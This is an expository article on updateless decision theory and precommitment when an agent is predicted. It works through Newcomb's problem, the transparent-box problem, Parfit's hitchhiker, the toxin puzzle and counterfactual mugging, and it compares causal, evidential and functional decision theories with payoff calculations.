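# Updateless decision theory and precommitment when the agent is predicted

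## Background: acts, policies and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most everyday choices, the world responds to an act only after the agent has performed it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, deals with situations where someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction beforehand, so earlier events depend on how the agent would behave later. An agent that follows UDT looks for the policy (a complete map from every observation it might receive to an act) that seems best according to its prior beliefs. It then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has received, even if another act now looks better.

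In this literature, a predictor is anyone or anything that forecasts the agent's choice with some stated accuracy and acts on the forecast. People seldom meet very accurate ones. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to meet them more often, since other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or weights. The discussion started, however, with Newcomb's problem, in which a person chooses whether to take one box or two.

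### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Nobody can now change the contents.

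| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Several assumptions simplify Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states more of them than most writers do: the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, the agent's utility rises in proportion to the money, and the agent has no reason to care about its reputation in later rounds.

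Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news of each act would be. The agent supposes that it has performed the act, revises its probabilities on that supposition, and takes the average payoff:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box, because at 99% accuracy it calculates a much higher expected payoff for doing so. Neal works out that one-boxing comes out ahead on this calculation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

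Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, and taking the clear box will not change that. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so the CDT agent takes both boxes without needing to estimate *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls one-boxing auspicious and two-boxing efficacious.

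One-boxers object that if two-boxers were rational, they would not predictably end up poorer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and they offer the smoking lesion problem as a counterexample to evidential decision theory (EDT). In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that chose whichever act would be better news would give up smoking for no benefit, which almost everyone thinks is a mistake. Refined versions of EDT avoid this mistake, on the ground that the agent already feels the craving and so learns nothing more by giving in to it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, deny that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to how it chooses, and anyone who predictably takes one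 box gets the money.

### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose a CDT agent learns that the predictor will examine it tomorrow, and it can buy a device today that will force it to take only the opaque box. By CDT's own standard, it should pay any price below $979,000. The device takes effect before the forecast, so it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, giving the agent an expected $990,000. Without the device, the agent knows that it will two-box and that the predictor will very probably foresee this, so its expected payoff is only $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same agent would refuse a device that stopped it from smoking in the lesion case, because quitting would not affect the lesion. A CDT agent that can plan ahead therefore treats the two problems differently, even though they look alike.

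Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the CDT agent would prefer to escape the device, because doing so would gain it $1,000.

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to a later act that one might not otherwise choose. Dynamic inconsistency means preferring one plan beforehand and a different act when the time comes. Both ideas entered economics in the mid-1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, examined how a person might hold a short-sighted later self to present intentions, and Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining explained how a negotiator can gain by cutting off its own options. In the familiar examples of Strotz's problem, such as dieting or saving, the person's tastes shift as the temptation draws near. The CDT agent wants money equally on both days, but the events its act can still cause change. This is closer to another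 pattern that Shefrin (2025) counts as dynamic inconsistency, in which people make contingency plans about the risks they will accept and then change their minds as the contingencies play out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, but irrational to one-box when it does. On this view, an agent that two-boxes may have prepared badly but chooses well given its situation. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists accept this inconsistency as rational, but object that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if it advises its followers to stop using it at the first opportunity.

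The dispute matters most for an agent that had no warning and no chance to precommit. MacDermott and colleagues observe that such an agent can get the same results as one that did precommit by acting as it would have bound itself to act. The predictor forecasts behaviour, so an accurate forecast will be the same whether a mechanical device or a settled habit of reasoning produces the one-boxing. Philosophers remain divided on whether this makes it rational to follow the habit even when the act clearly leaves the agent worse off.

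### From acts to policies

A general definition of "acting as one would have precommitted" requires a clear account of what happens when an agent learns something. In the standard account, Bayesian updating, the agent starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a given observation into account. After the observation, it discards the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one.

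Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a prior probability of 30%. Its barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and before 20% of dry ones. The prior probability of a falling barometer followed by rain is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and that of a falling barometer followed by a dry day is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the barometer falls, the updated probability of rain is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, about 63%. If it holds steady, the same arithmetic gives about 10%. If carrying an umbrella lowers the agent's utility by one unit and getting soaked lowers it by three, the agent does best to carry the umbrella when the barometer falls and leave it at home otherwise.

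Each of those choices is an act, a single choice in a single situation, and the pair of them is a policy. Two possible observations and two possible acts give four policies, which the agent can compare ex ante, using its prior before it looks at the barometer. The expected cost is 1.00 for always carrying the umbrella, 0.90 for never carrying it, 0.56 for carrying it only when the barometer is falling, and 1.34 for carrying it only when the barometer is steady. The best policy consists of the same acts the agent would choose by updating.

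The rule for choosing a policy π can be written as follows, where *w* stands for a possible world, P(*w*) for its prior probability, and U(*w*, π) for the utility that results in that world if the agent follows π:

**Choose the π that maximises Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π)**

An agent is updateless if it evaluates policies using its prior probabilities and then acts as the best policy prescribes. It is updateful if it evaluates acts using probabilities updated on what it has observed. Dai gave two algorithms based on the updateless approach. UDT1 picks the best output for the input it receives, while UDT1.1 picks the best whole policy and then applies it.

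In the barometer case the updateless and updateful agents behave identically, and this is no accident. Suppose that each world settles which observation *o* the agent receives, and that the policy affects utility in a world only through the act which the agent performs there. Write π(*o*) for that act and u for the resulting utility. Then one can group the worlds by observation, and the sum becomes:

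**Σ_o P(o) × [ Σ_w P(w | o) × u(w, π(o)) ]**

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act π(*o*) after the agent has updated on *o*. Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, so the agent can maximise the brackets one at a time, and the weight P(*o*) does not affect which act is best. The best policy therefore lists the best act for each observation after updating on it. For observations with prior probability zero, the formula does not determine the act. This is why economists and engineers can usually either choose a whole policy in advance or choose each act after updating, whichever is more convenient.

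A predictor breaks the argument's second supposition. If someone forecasts what the agent would do on seeing *o*, and acts on the forecast, then the entry π(*o*) affects the agent's utility in worlds where it sees something else. The brackets can then no longer be maximized separately, because an act that lowers utility in its own bracket may raise it by several times as much in another. Copies cause a similar problem if they receive different observations and share a payoff, because the payoff then depends on two entries of the policy at once. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the rival theories all recommend the same act where events correlate with the agent's act exactly when the act causes them.

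Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is the simplest case in which policies matter, because the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses and its policy consists of one act. If the two worlds are "the predictor is right this time", with prior probability 0.99, and "the predictor is wrong this time", with prior probability 0.01, the formula gives $990,000 for the policy of one-boxing and $11,000 for the policy of two-boxing. EDT gives the same figures, but this calculation does not treat the act as evidence. The CDT agent bought the device because of these same figures.

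To calculate the term U(*w*, π) in the formula, the agent must decide what else would have been different if its policy had been different, in particular whether the forecast would have been. The formula does not specify this, and decision theories that choose between policies can differ on it.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to try to answer that question. An FDT agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses as if it were fixing that output wherever anyone computes or models the function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither influences the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. When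 an FDT agent imagines itself taking both boxes, it also imagines the predictor's model of it doing so, and hence an empty opaque box, so it takes only the opaque box. The agent does not treat a merely statistical link this way, so it smokes in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares write their formulas in terms of acts, but they say they prefer a version that ranges over policies, which brings FDT very close to UDT.

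MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories using mechanised causal graphs. In an ordinary causal graph, nodes represent events (the decision, the forecast, the payoff) and arrows represent influences between them. A mechanised graph adds a node for the rule that governs each event. The rule for the agent's decision is its decision rule, which in a problem with one decision is its policy. The forecast depends on this rule and not on the act itself. A CDT agent asks what would happen if an outside intervention set the act, which would cut the act off from the rule and leave the forecast unchanged. An EDT agent treats the act as evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast. An FDT agent asks what would happen if the rule were different, which would change both the act and the forecast.

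This allows MacDermott and colleagues to separate two features that FDT combines. One is updatelessness, which means that the agent selects a policy and does not condition on what it has observed. They stress that it must do both, because an agent that selects a policy while still conditioning on its observation will generally choose the same act as before. The other feature is the notion of dependence, which may be evidential, physically causal or logical. Under logical dependence, a change to a program's behaviour changes the behaviour of every instance of that program. Combining each of the three notions of dependence with either the presence or absence of updatelessness gives six theories. The table shows how they perform in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, in which two agents with identical source code each gain by defecting whatever the other does, yet both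 do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Opaque Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The act, as evidence | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | The act's physical effects | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | The act's logical effects | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | The policy, as evidence | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | The policy's physical effects | One box | Defect |
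| FDT | The policy's logical effects | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that follows updateless CDT takes one box, because the predictor has examined the agent and the agent's policy is one of the physical causes of the prediction. But it defects against its twin, because physically changing one agent's policy doesn't change the twin's. Choosing policies is therefore not enough to secure cooperation between copies. The agent also needs an evidential or logical view of what depends on its choice.

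UDT's place in this scheme is a little uncertain. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant it to be evidential as well as updateless, but they prefer to class its notion of dependence as logical, like FDT's. Neither theory has a full formal definition, so the comparison can only be loose. The missing definition is also a practical weakness. A CDT agent can learn what its acts cause by running experiments, but nobody has yet explained how an agent could find out, even in principle, what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical and point out that people reason about such things tolerably well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT would probably be an adequate substitute, since it requires only observed correlations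 and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

### What a real predictor would be like

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks a well-funded, unscrupulous experimenter could stage Newcomb's problem today with a less accurate predictor, although philosophers have often dismissed the problem as science fiction. The predictor would sort people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It would then predict each person's choice from the share of earlier participants in the same category who took one box. To collect those shares, the experimenter would first have to convince many people, falsely, that an accurate predictor already existed. In two of Neal's worked examples, which use invented figures, the best attainable accuracy is about 71% and 77%. Both are far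 below 99% but easily high enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices.

Participants must also not know both their own category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it. Someone who knew both could work out the probability that the opaque box contains the money before she chose. She would then learn nothing more about its contents from her choice, and the puzzle would disappear.

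Neal would take both boxes from this predictor. He regards the case as a more complicated smoking lesion, in which upbringing, education and temperament influence both the choice and the forecast. An FDT agent might well agree with him, because a forecast from birthplace and brain volume involves no model of this participant's reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares say expressly that mere correlation does not amount to subjunctive dependence. One could reply that people who reason alike share part of a decision function. Either way, what to do depends on how the predictor achieves its accuracy as well as on how accurate it is.

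Neal argues that to be around 99.99% accurate, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so the participant could not tell whether she was real or simulated. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box if she is simulated, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. At even odds, the expected gain from taking one box is $499,500, provided that the simulated participant cares what happens to the real one. A causal decision theorist should therefore also take one box, and the argument does not appeal to policies.

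A program on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict than a human. The predictor could copy the program's state, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and learn its choice with certainty before the original began to deliberate. Neal treats this as a different problem from the one human choosers face, and thinks it is unclear whether the right decision for an AI would be the same.

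## The transparent-box problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the agent can't see whether that box contains money before it chooses. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) contains a version with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to compare decision theories. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only the large box if it sees that box full. The agent then looks at the boxes and takes either the large one or both.

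The agent may see a full box or an empty one and can respond to each in two ways, which makes four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, their expected payoffs ex ante are:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take the large box only | Take the large box only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
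| Take both | Take the large box only | $10,010 |

The best policy earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 from the cases in which the predictor foresees the agent's restraint, plus 0.01 × $1,000 from the cases in which it errs and the agent, seeing an empty box, picks up the small one as well. Always taking both earns 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000. Writing *p* for the predictor's accuracy, the best policy beats always taking both when:

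**p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000**

This simplifies to 1,999,000*p* > 1,000,000, so *p* must exceed about 50.03%. The threshold is slightly lower than with an opaque box, because an agent that sees the large box is empty can still take the $1,000.

### After the agent has looked

An agent that has seen the million and updated on it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes, as before, and this time the EDT agent does too. When the large box was opaque, the EDT agent's choice was evidence about the contents. Now it already knows the contents, so leaving the small box would be evidence only that it will get $1,000 less. Both agents also take both boxes when the large one is empty, so both follow the policy with expected winnings of $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues observe that either agent would accept a binding commitment to leave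 the small box if the large one is full, since this would raise its expected winnings to $990,010.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold. If it can't see into the boxes, it faces the opaque problem again, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. They find this alarming, since economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. The CDT agent would gain nothing from a blindfold, because it takes both boxes whether or not it can see into them.

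Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, recounts another case, due to Frank Arntzenius, in which information harms an EDT agent. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Given either announcement, betting on the Red Sox leaves the agent $1 better off, so the EDT agent backs them every time and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. The CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and expects to win $7. An agent that settled its betting policy before any announcement would also back the Yankees.

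MacDermott and colleagues compare six decision theories. In the transparent-box problem, the three updateful theories, including updateful FDT, condition on seeing the full box and take both boxes. The three updateless theories do not condition on it and take only the large box. Updateless CDT is among them, so taking only the large box, unlike cooperation between twins, does not require FDT's logical notion of dependence.

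In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, an FDT agent that sees a million dollars in the box uses the observation to identify which output of its decision function it is now settling, namely the output for "full". It does not use the observation to revise its probabilities, so it can still give weight to the possibility that the box is empty. As in the opaque problem, when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines an empty box, although this time it can see a full one. It reasons that the procedure for responding to a full box runs in the predictor's model whether or not the agent ever carries it out, so the procedure should return the output that is better overall.

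The two sides compare different groups. Suppose that 100 agents who would leave the small box and 100 who would take both face a 99% accurate predictor. About 99 of the first group and one of the second see a full box. Among the agents who see a full box, the one who takes both ends up $1,000 richer than the others. Across all 200, those who would leave the small box average $979,010 more than those who would take both. CDT and EDT agents compare only those who see a full box, while an updateless agent compares all 200.

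### What the predictor has to forecast

Without the words "on seeing the large box full" in the predictor's rule, some agents would be impossible to predict with 99% accuracy. If the predictor filled the box whenever it expected the agent to take one box, an agent could adopt the policy of taking both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. Either forecast would then be wrong.

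Meacham discusses an older transparent-box case, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and deals with this difficulty by barring such agents from the game. That leaves agents with the opposite disposition, who take one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty. They would make either forecast come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty for them. Under his rules, an agent can expect the million only if it would take the large box alone whether it saw the box full or empty. The best policy therefore differs from the one in Drescher's version, although both problems have the same name.

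MacDermott and colleagues follow Drescher and avoid the difficulty by making the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, as in their graph of the opaque problem. The rule specifies how the agent would respond to a full box, even if the box turns out to be empty, so the predictor can act on a forecast of that response without the decision and the forecast each determining the other.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

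According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think it rational to take both transparent boxes. Many of the same people have the opposite intuition about a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce payment, but she can predict with 99% accuracy whether he would pay, and she takes him only if she predicts that he will. Suppose he values survival at $1,000,000 and death at $0.

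Pay in town: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) = $989,901

Refuse in town: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.0025%. More generally, if the hitchhiker values his life at *L* and the fare is *f*, the threshold is *L* ÷ (2*L* − *f*). A driver with 99% accuracy could charge almost $989,900 before refusing became the better policy.

Once he is in town, a CDT agent sees that paying would cost him $100 and gain him nothing. An EDT agent concludes the same, because he already knows he is safe. Both would refuse to pay, so the driver predicts this and leaves them in the desert 99 times in 100.

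Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare in Parfit's hitchhiker at $1,000 and argue that it is then equivalent to the transparent-box problem. Subtracting $1,000 from every payoff in the latter confirms this, assuming the agent takes the small box when the large one is empty. The agent then gets $999,000 for leaving the small box when the large one is full, $1,000,000 for taking both, and nothing when the large one is empty. In the hitchhiker problem, these are the payoffs for paying the driver, refusing to pay after the rescue, and being left behind.

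Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people's intuitions about the two problems differ because the money is the vivid part of the transparent-box problem and death in the desert is the vivid part of Parfit's hitchhiker, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. But if the hitchhiker would feel more than $100 worth of guilt for not paying, he should pay even under CDT, and the puzzle disappears. The problem therefore has to assume that he cares only about his life and his money.

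The hitchhiker also has to know himself fairly well. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, the driver can detect lies, and they assume the agent can foresee what he would do in town. A man who sincerely but wrongly believed he would pay could convince this driver, get his ride and then keep the money, but he would not fool a driver who predicted what he would do.

### Why solving the last choice first fails

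Game theorists usually solve a problem with several stages by backward induction. They find the best act at the last stage, take it as given, and work back to the start. Here the last stage is the choice in town, where refusing to pay saves $100. The driver can work this out, so she predicts refusal and drives on. Each step looks correct, but a man who reasons this way will probably die because he would refuse to pay $100.

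When the hitchhiker works out what to do in town, he holds fixed that he is already there, and therefore that the driver predicted he would pay. He concludes that he should refuse, and from this he infers that the driver predicted refusal. This contradicts his starting assumption, but he never checks whether refusing is still best when the prediction depends on his choice.

Let *a* be what he would do in town, *r*(*a*) the probability that the driver rescues a man who would do *a*, and *u*(*a*) the value to him of being in town and doing *a*. Backward induction picks the act with the highest *u*(*a*) and only afterwards looks up *r*(*a*). Ex ante, the value of the policy is the product:

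**V(a) = r(a) × u(a)**

Refusing raises *u* from $999,900 to $1,000,000 but lowers *r* from 0.99 to 0.01. If *r* were the same for both acts, the act with the higher *u* would also have the higher *V*, and he could safely work backwards, much as the agent with the barometer could choose each act separately.

Backward induction handles the prediction well if the hitchhiker can bind himself. Suppose he can sign an enforceable contract in the desert, with a penalty of more than $100 for not paying. He signs because the contract would make him pay in town, and the driver, predicting this, would take him. Without the contract, backward induction gives him no reason to pay, even though paying would have had the same effect on the prediction.

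A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. Wolfgang Schwarz defends this approach in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like someone else's. When two prisoners both defect, each can see that mutual cooperation would have been better, but neither could have brought it about alone. Schwarz holds that an agent can similarly choose rationally at every stage and still end up with a plan that is worse than another. The hitchhiker cannot control the payment while he is in the desert, and by the time he is in town the rescue has already happened.

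Schwarz is responding to a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, in which the best causal plan differs from the best causal acts even though the agent observes nothing between the acts. The case is a Newcomb problem in which the small box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25.

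| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccuracy | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccuracy | $175 | −$25 |

For a fixed forecast, the last plan pays more than the first, and the second pays more than the third. A causal planner therefore rejects both plans that bet on accuracy. But when the time comes, a CDT agent that trusts the predictor will bet on accuracy. Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for two-boxing, which is that nobody should knowingly choose an option that leaves them worse off than some alternative. Schwarz replies that this principle applies only to alternatives the agent can bring about at the moment of choice, and the agent never controls both choices at once.

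This position is consistent, but it does not settle what an agent controls when someone forecasts its choice. With a reliable predictor, taking one box and betting on accuracy pays $125 almost every time, more than any other plan. This plan looks inferior in the table only because each column holds the forecast fixed while the plan changes. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT chooses those two acts one after the other, though it would not choose them as a plan. An FDT agent could agree that its later self is like another agent and still deny that the two choose independently, just as it denies this about itself and its twin.

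### Perfect Prediction Equilibrium

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, change the rule for solving games so that each player takes account of how earlier players would have responded to a forecast of its move. They compare this reasoning about the past to Stackelberg competition in economics, where a firm that moves first allows for its rival's reaction. They claim that an earlier event can depend counterfactually on a later choice, meaning that the event would have been different if the choice had been different. They do not claim that the choice causes the event or that anyone can change the past.

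One example, called the assurance game, has much the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. Peter can decline to trust Mary, in which case both get 0. If he trusts her, she can either cooperate, so that both get 1, or default, so that she gets 2 and he gets −1. By backward induction, Mary would default if Peter trusted her, so he declines and both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues instead look for an outcome that would still occur if both players foresaw it from the start. Suppose both foresee that Mary will default. Peter would then decline, because 0 is better for him than −1, and Mary would never get the chance to default. The players therefore cannot correctly foresee default, so Fourny and colleagues eliminate it, a step they call preemption. Peter now chooses between 0 for declining and 1 for trusting, so he trusts Mary, and cooperation is her only remaining option. If both foresee cooperation,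 neither has a reason to depart from it.

Mary is still physically able to default once Peter has trusted her. She rules it out because, if she were going to default, Peter would have foreseen it and she would not now be making the choice. The FDT agent reasons in much the same way when it sees the full box.

Fourny and colleagues prove that a finite game has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players, provided that the players know every earlier move, have no ties in their preferences and face no chance events. The players must also all reason in this way and know that the others do. One player may still do worse than under backward induction, but the gains can be large. In another of their games, two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of money or leave it for a referee to add a dollar. The first player takes the first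 dollar under backward induction, whereas the players let the pot grow to the end in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

Because the theory excludes chance, it cannot handle a driver who is right only 99% of the time. It also selects a single path through the game and does not specify what to do off that path. Updateless decision theory does specify this, and an agent facing a fallible predictor needs such guidance because it will sometimes find an empty box.

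Fourny and colleagues regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational but making different assumptions about whether the forecast would have varied with the choice. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, think the two-boxers' assumption is a mistake. In the hitchhiker problem, at least, we are told that the driver's forecast usually matches what the man would do, so it is hard to see how the man could be free to assume otherwise.

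### The toxin puzzle, assurances and resolute choice

Philosophers had discussed similar problems before Dai proposed UDT. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire who can detect intentions offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her in the morning, and she can keep the money whether or not she drinks. By the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and because she knows this at midnight, it seems she cannot form the intention.

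Kavka concluded that people cannot intend to do something merely because having the intention would benefit them. They need reasons for the act itself. His rules forbid outside help, such as a side bet that the person would lose by not drinking, so the billionaire is asking for an earlier commitment that exists only in the person's mind. An agent that acts on the best policy would drink, and because it knows this, it can easily form the intention.

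David Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" (1994) implies that the hitchhiker should pay. Gauthier argued that it is rational to honour a sincere assurance if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never given the assurance. The hitchhiker who pays loses $100 but is alive, whereas he would have died without giving the assurance. This account requires the agent to have actually committed itself earlier by giving an assurance, but it requires no device to enforce that commitment.

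Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends "resolute choice". A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and later carries it out because it adopted that plan, even if it would now choose differently by comparing only the remaining options. A sophisticated hitchhiker predicts that he will refuse to pay and plans around it, whereas a resolute one decides in the desert to pay and then does so. Resolute choice also starts from a real commitment, in this case the agent's earlier decision.

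Suppose the driver finds the man unconscious. From what she knows about him, she predicts that he would pay on waking up in town, so she takes him there. He has given no assurance and made no plan, so he has nothing to honour under Gauthier's principle and no resolution to carry out under McClennen's. An updateless agent in his position would still pay, because its policy of paying leads the driver to take it to town. It needs only to act as if it had made a commitment to pay.

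### Binding as an ability

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, take the opposite view, that the ability to bind oneself is useful but lacking it is not irrational. They reach this view through puzzles about infinitely many choices. In one that Meacham describes, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its share of the apple to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 to her. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting one more leaves her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

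No predictor is involved here, so binding can also benefit agents whom no one predicts. Eve would do well to bind herself to some finite number of pieces. No finite number is best, because one more piece is always better, so here too she cannot exactly follow the instruction to choose the best policy and can only choose one that is good enough.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that a rule about whole sequences would not motivate any individual choice. On their view, Eve needs a real means of binding herself, and without one, she has no reason to act as if she had one. The same reasoning would excuse the hitchhiker who refuses to pay.

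Meacham states the general idea as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He separates two meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra options, such as signing a contract, that take it directly to the result of a chosen plan, or it might have the willpower to carry out any plan it makes. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options, because willpower would not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. If its plan agrees with the theory, it would have acted that way anyway, and if the plan conflicts with the theory, the agent stops following the theory by carrying it out.

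This argument also bears on resolute choice. A CDT agent that becomes resolute and pays the driver has started to choose its acts by a different rule, rather than simply adding self-control to CDT.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it to an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appeal to randomised acts, and he thinks the two are equally unsuccessful. MacDermott and colleagues count his work, like Gauthier's, among the proposals to choose the best policy instead of the best act. Under such a proposal, the agent should act as if it had bound itself, whether or not it ever could have.

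He also shows that the principle would favour EDT over CDT. An EDT agent that can bind itself before it sees the transparent boxes will do so and get rich, so its losses without binding would not count against EDT. But suppose that in the opaque problem the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Binding can't causally affect that forecast, so even a CDT agent that can bind itself takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000. An EDT agent would still bind itself to take one box, because doing so would be good news about the forecast. "Act as you would have precommitted" therefore gives different advice depending on what the agent thinks its commitment could have influenced.

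The advice also depends on what the agent knew at the start. Meacham considers an agent whose initial beliefs already include the contents of both boxes. Even an EDT agent that can bind itself takes both boxes in this case, because it never expects to gain by leaving the small one. An updateless agent can reach a different answer only if it evaluates its policies from a prior under which the contents of the boxes are uncertain.

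## Counterfactual mugging and the first updateless algorithm

The hitchhiker who pays $100 in town has had his life saved, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which an agent that pays gets nothing in return. A predictor that never lies tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, when the predictor tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

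Nesov points out that an agent who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay. The agent in his problem had no such chance, so only its way of reasoning can make it pay. In a postscript, he rules out two other motives. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so a reputation for paying would be useless. The coin is also deterministic, so even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in practically all of them, and almost no other version of the agent exists to receive the $10,000.

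### What paying is worth before and after the toss

Let *p* be the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts what the agent would do if asked. Ex ante, the two policies are worth:

**Pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × p × $10,000 = $5,000p − $50**

**Refuse: ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000p**

With a perfect predictor, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero. At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy *p* exceeds 50.5%, which is only slightly better than chance. For a request of *c* and a reward of *R*, the threshold is ½ + *c*/(2*R*).

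An agent that updates on seeing tails assigns it probability one. By its calculation, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, however accurate the predictor is. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse, although both would have committed to paying if offered the chance before the toss.

The earlier policy formula has one bracket for each observation. A policy of paying when asked for $100 costs $100 in the bracket for that request and earns up to $10,000 in the bracket for heads. Once the agent updates on the request, it discards the heads bracket, which contained the only reason to pay.

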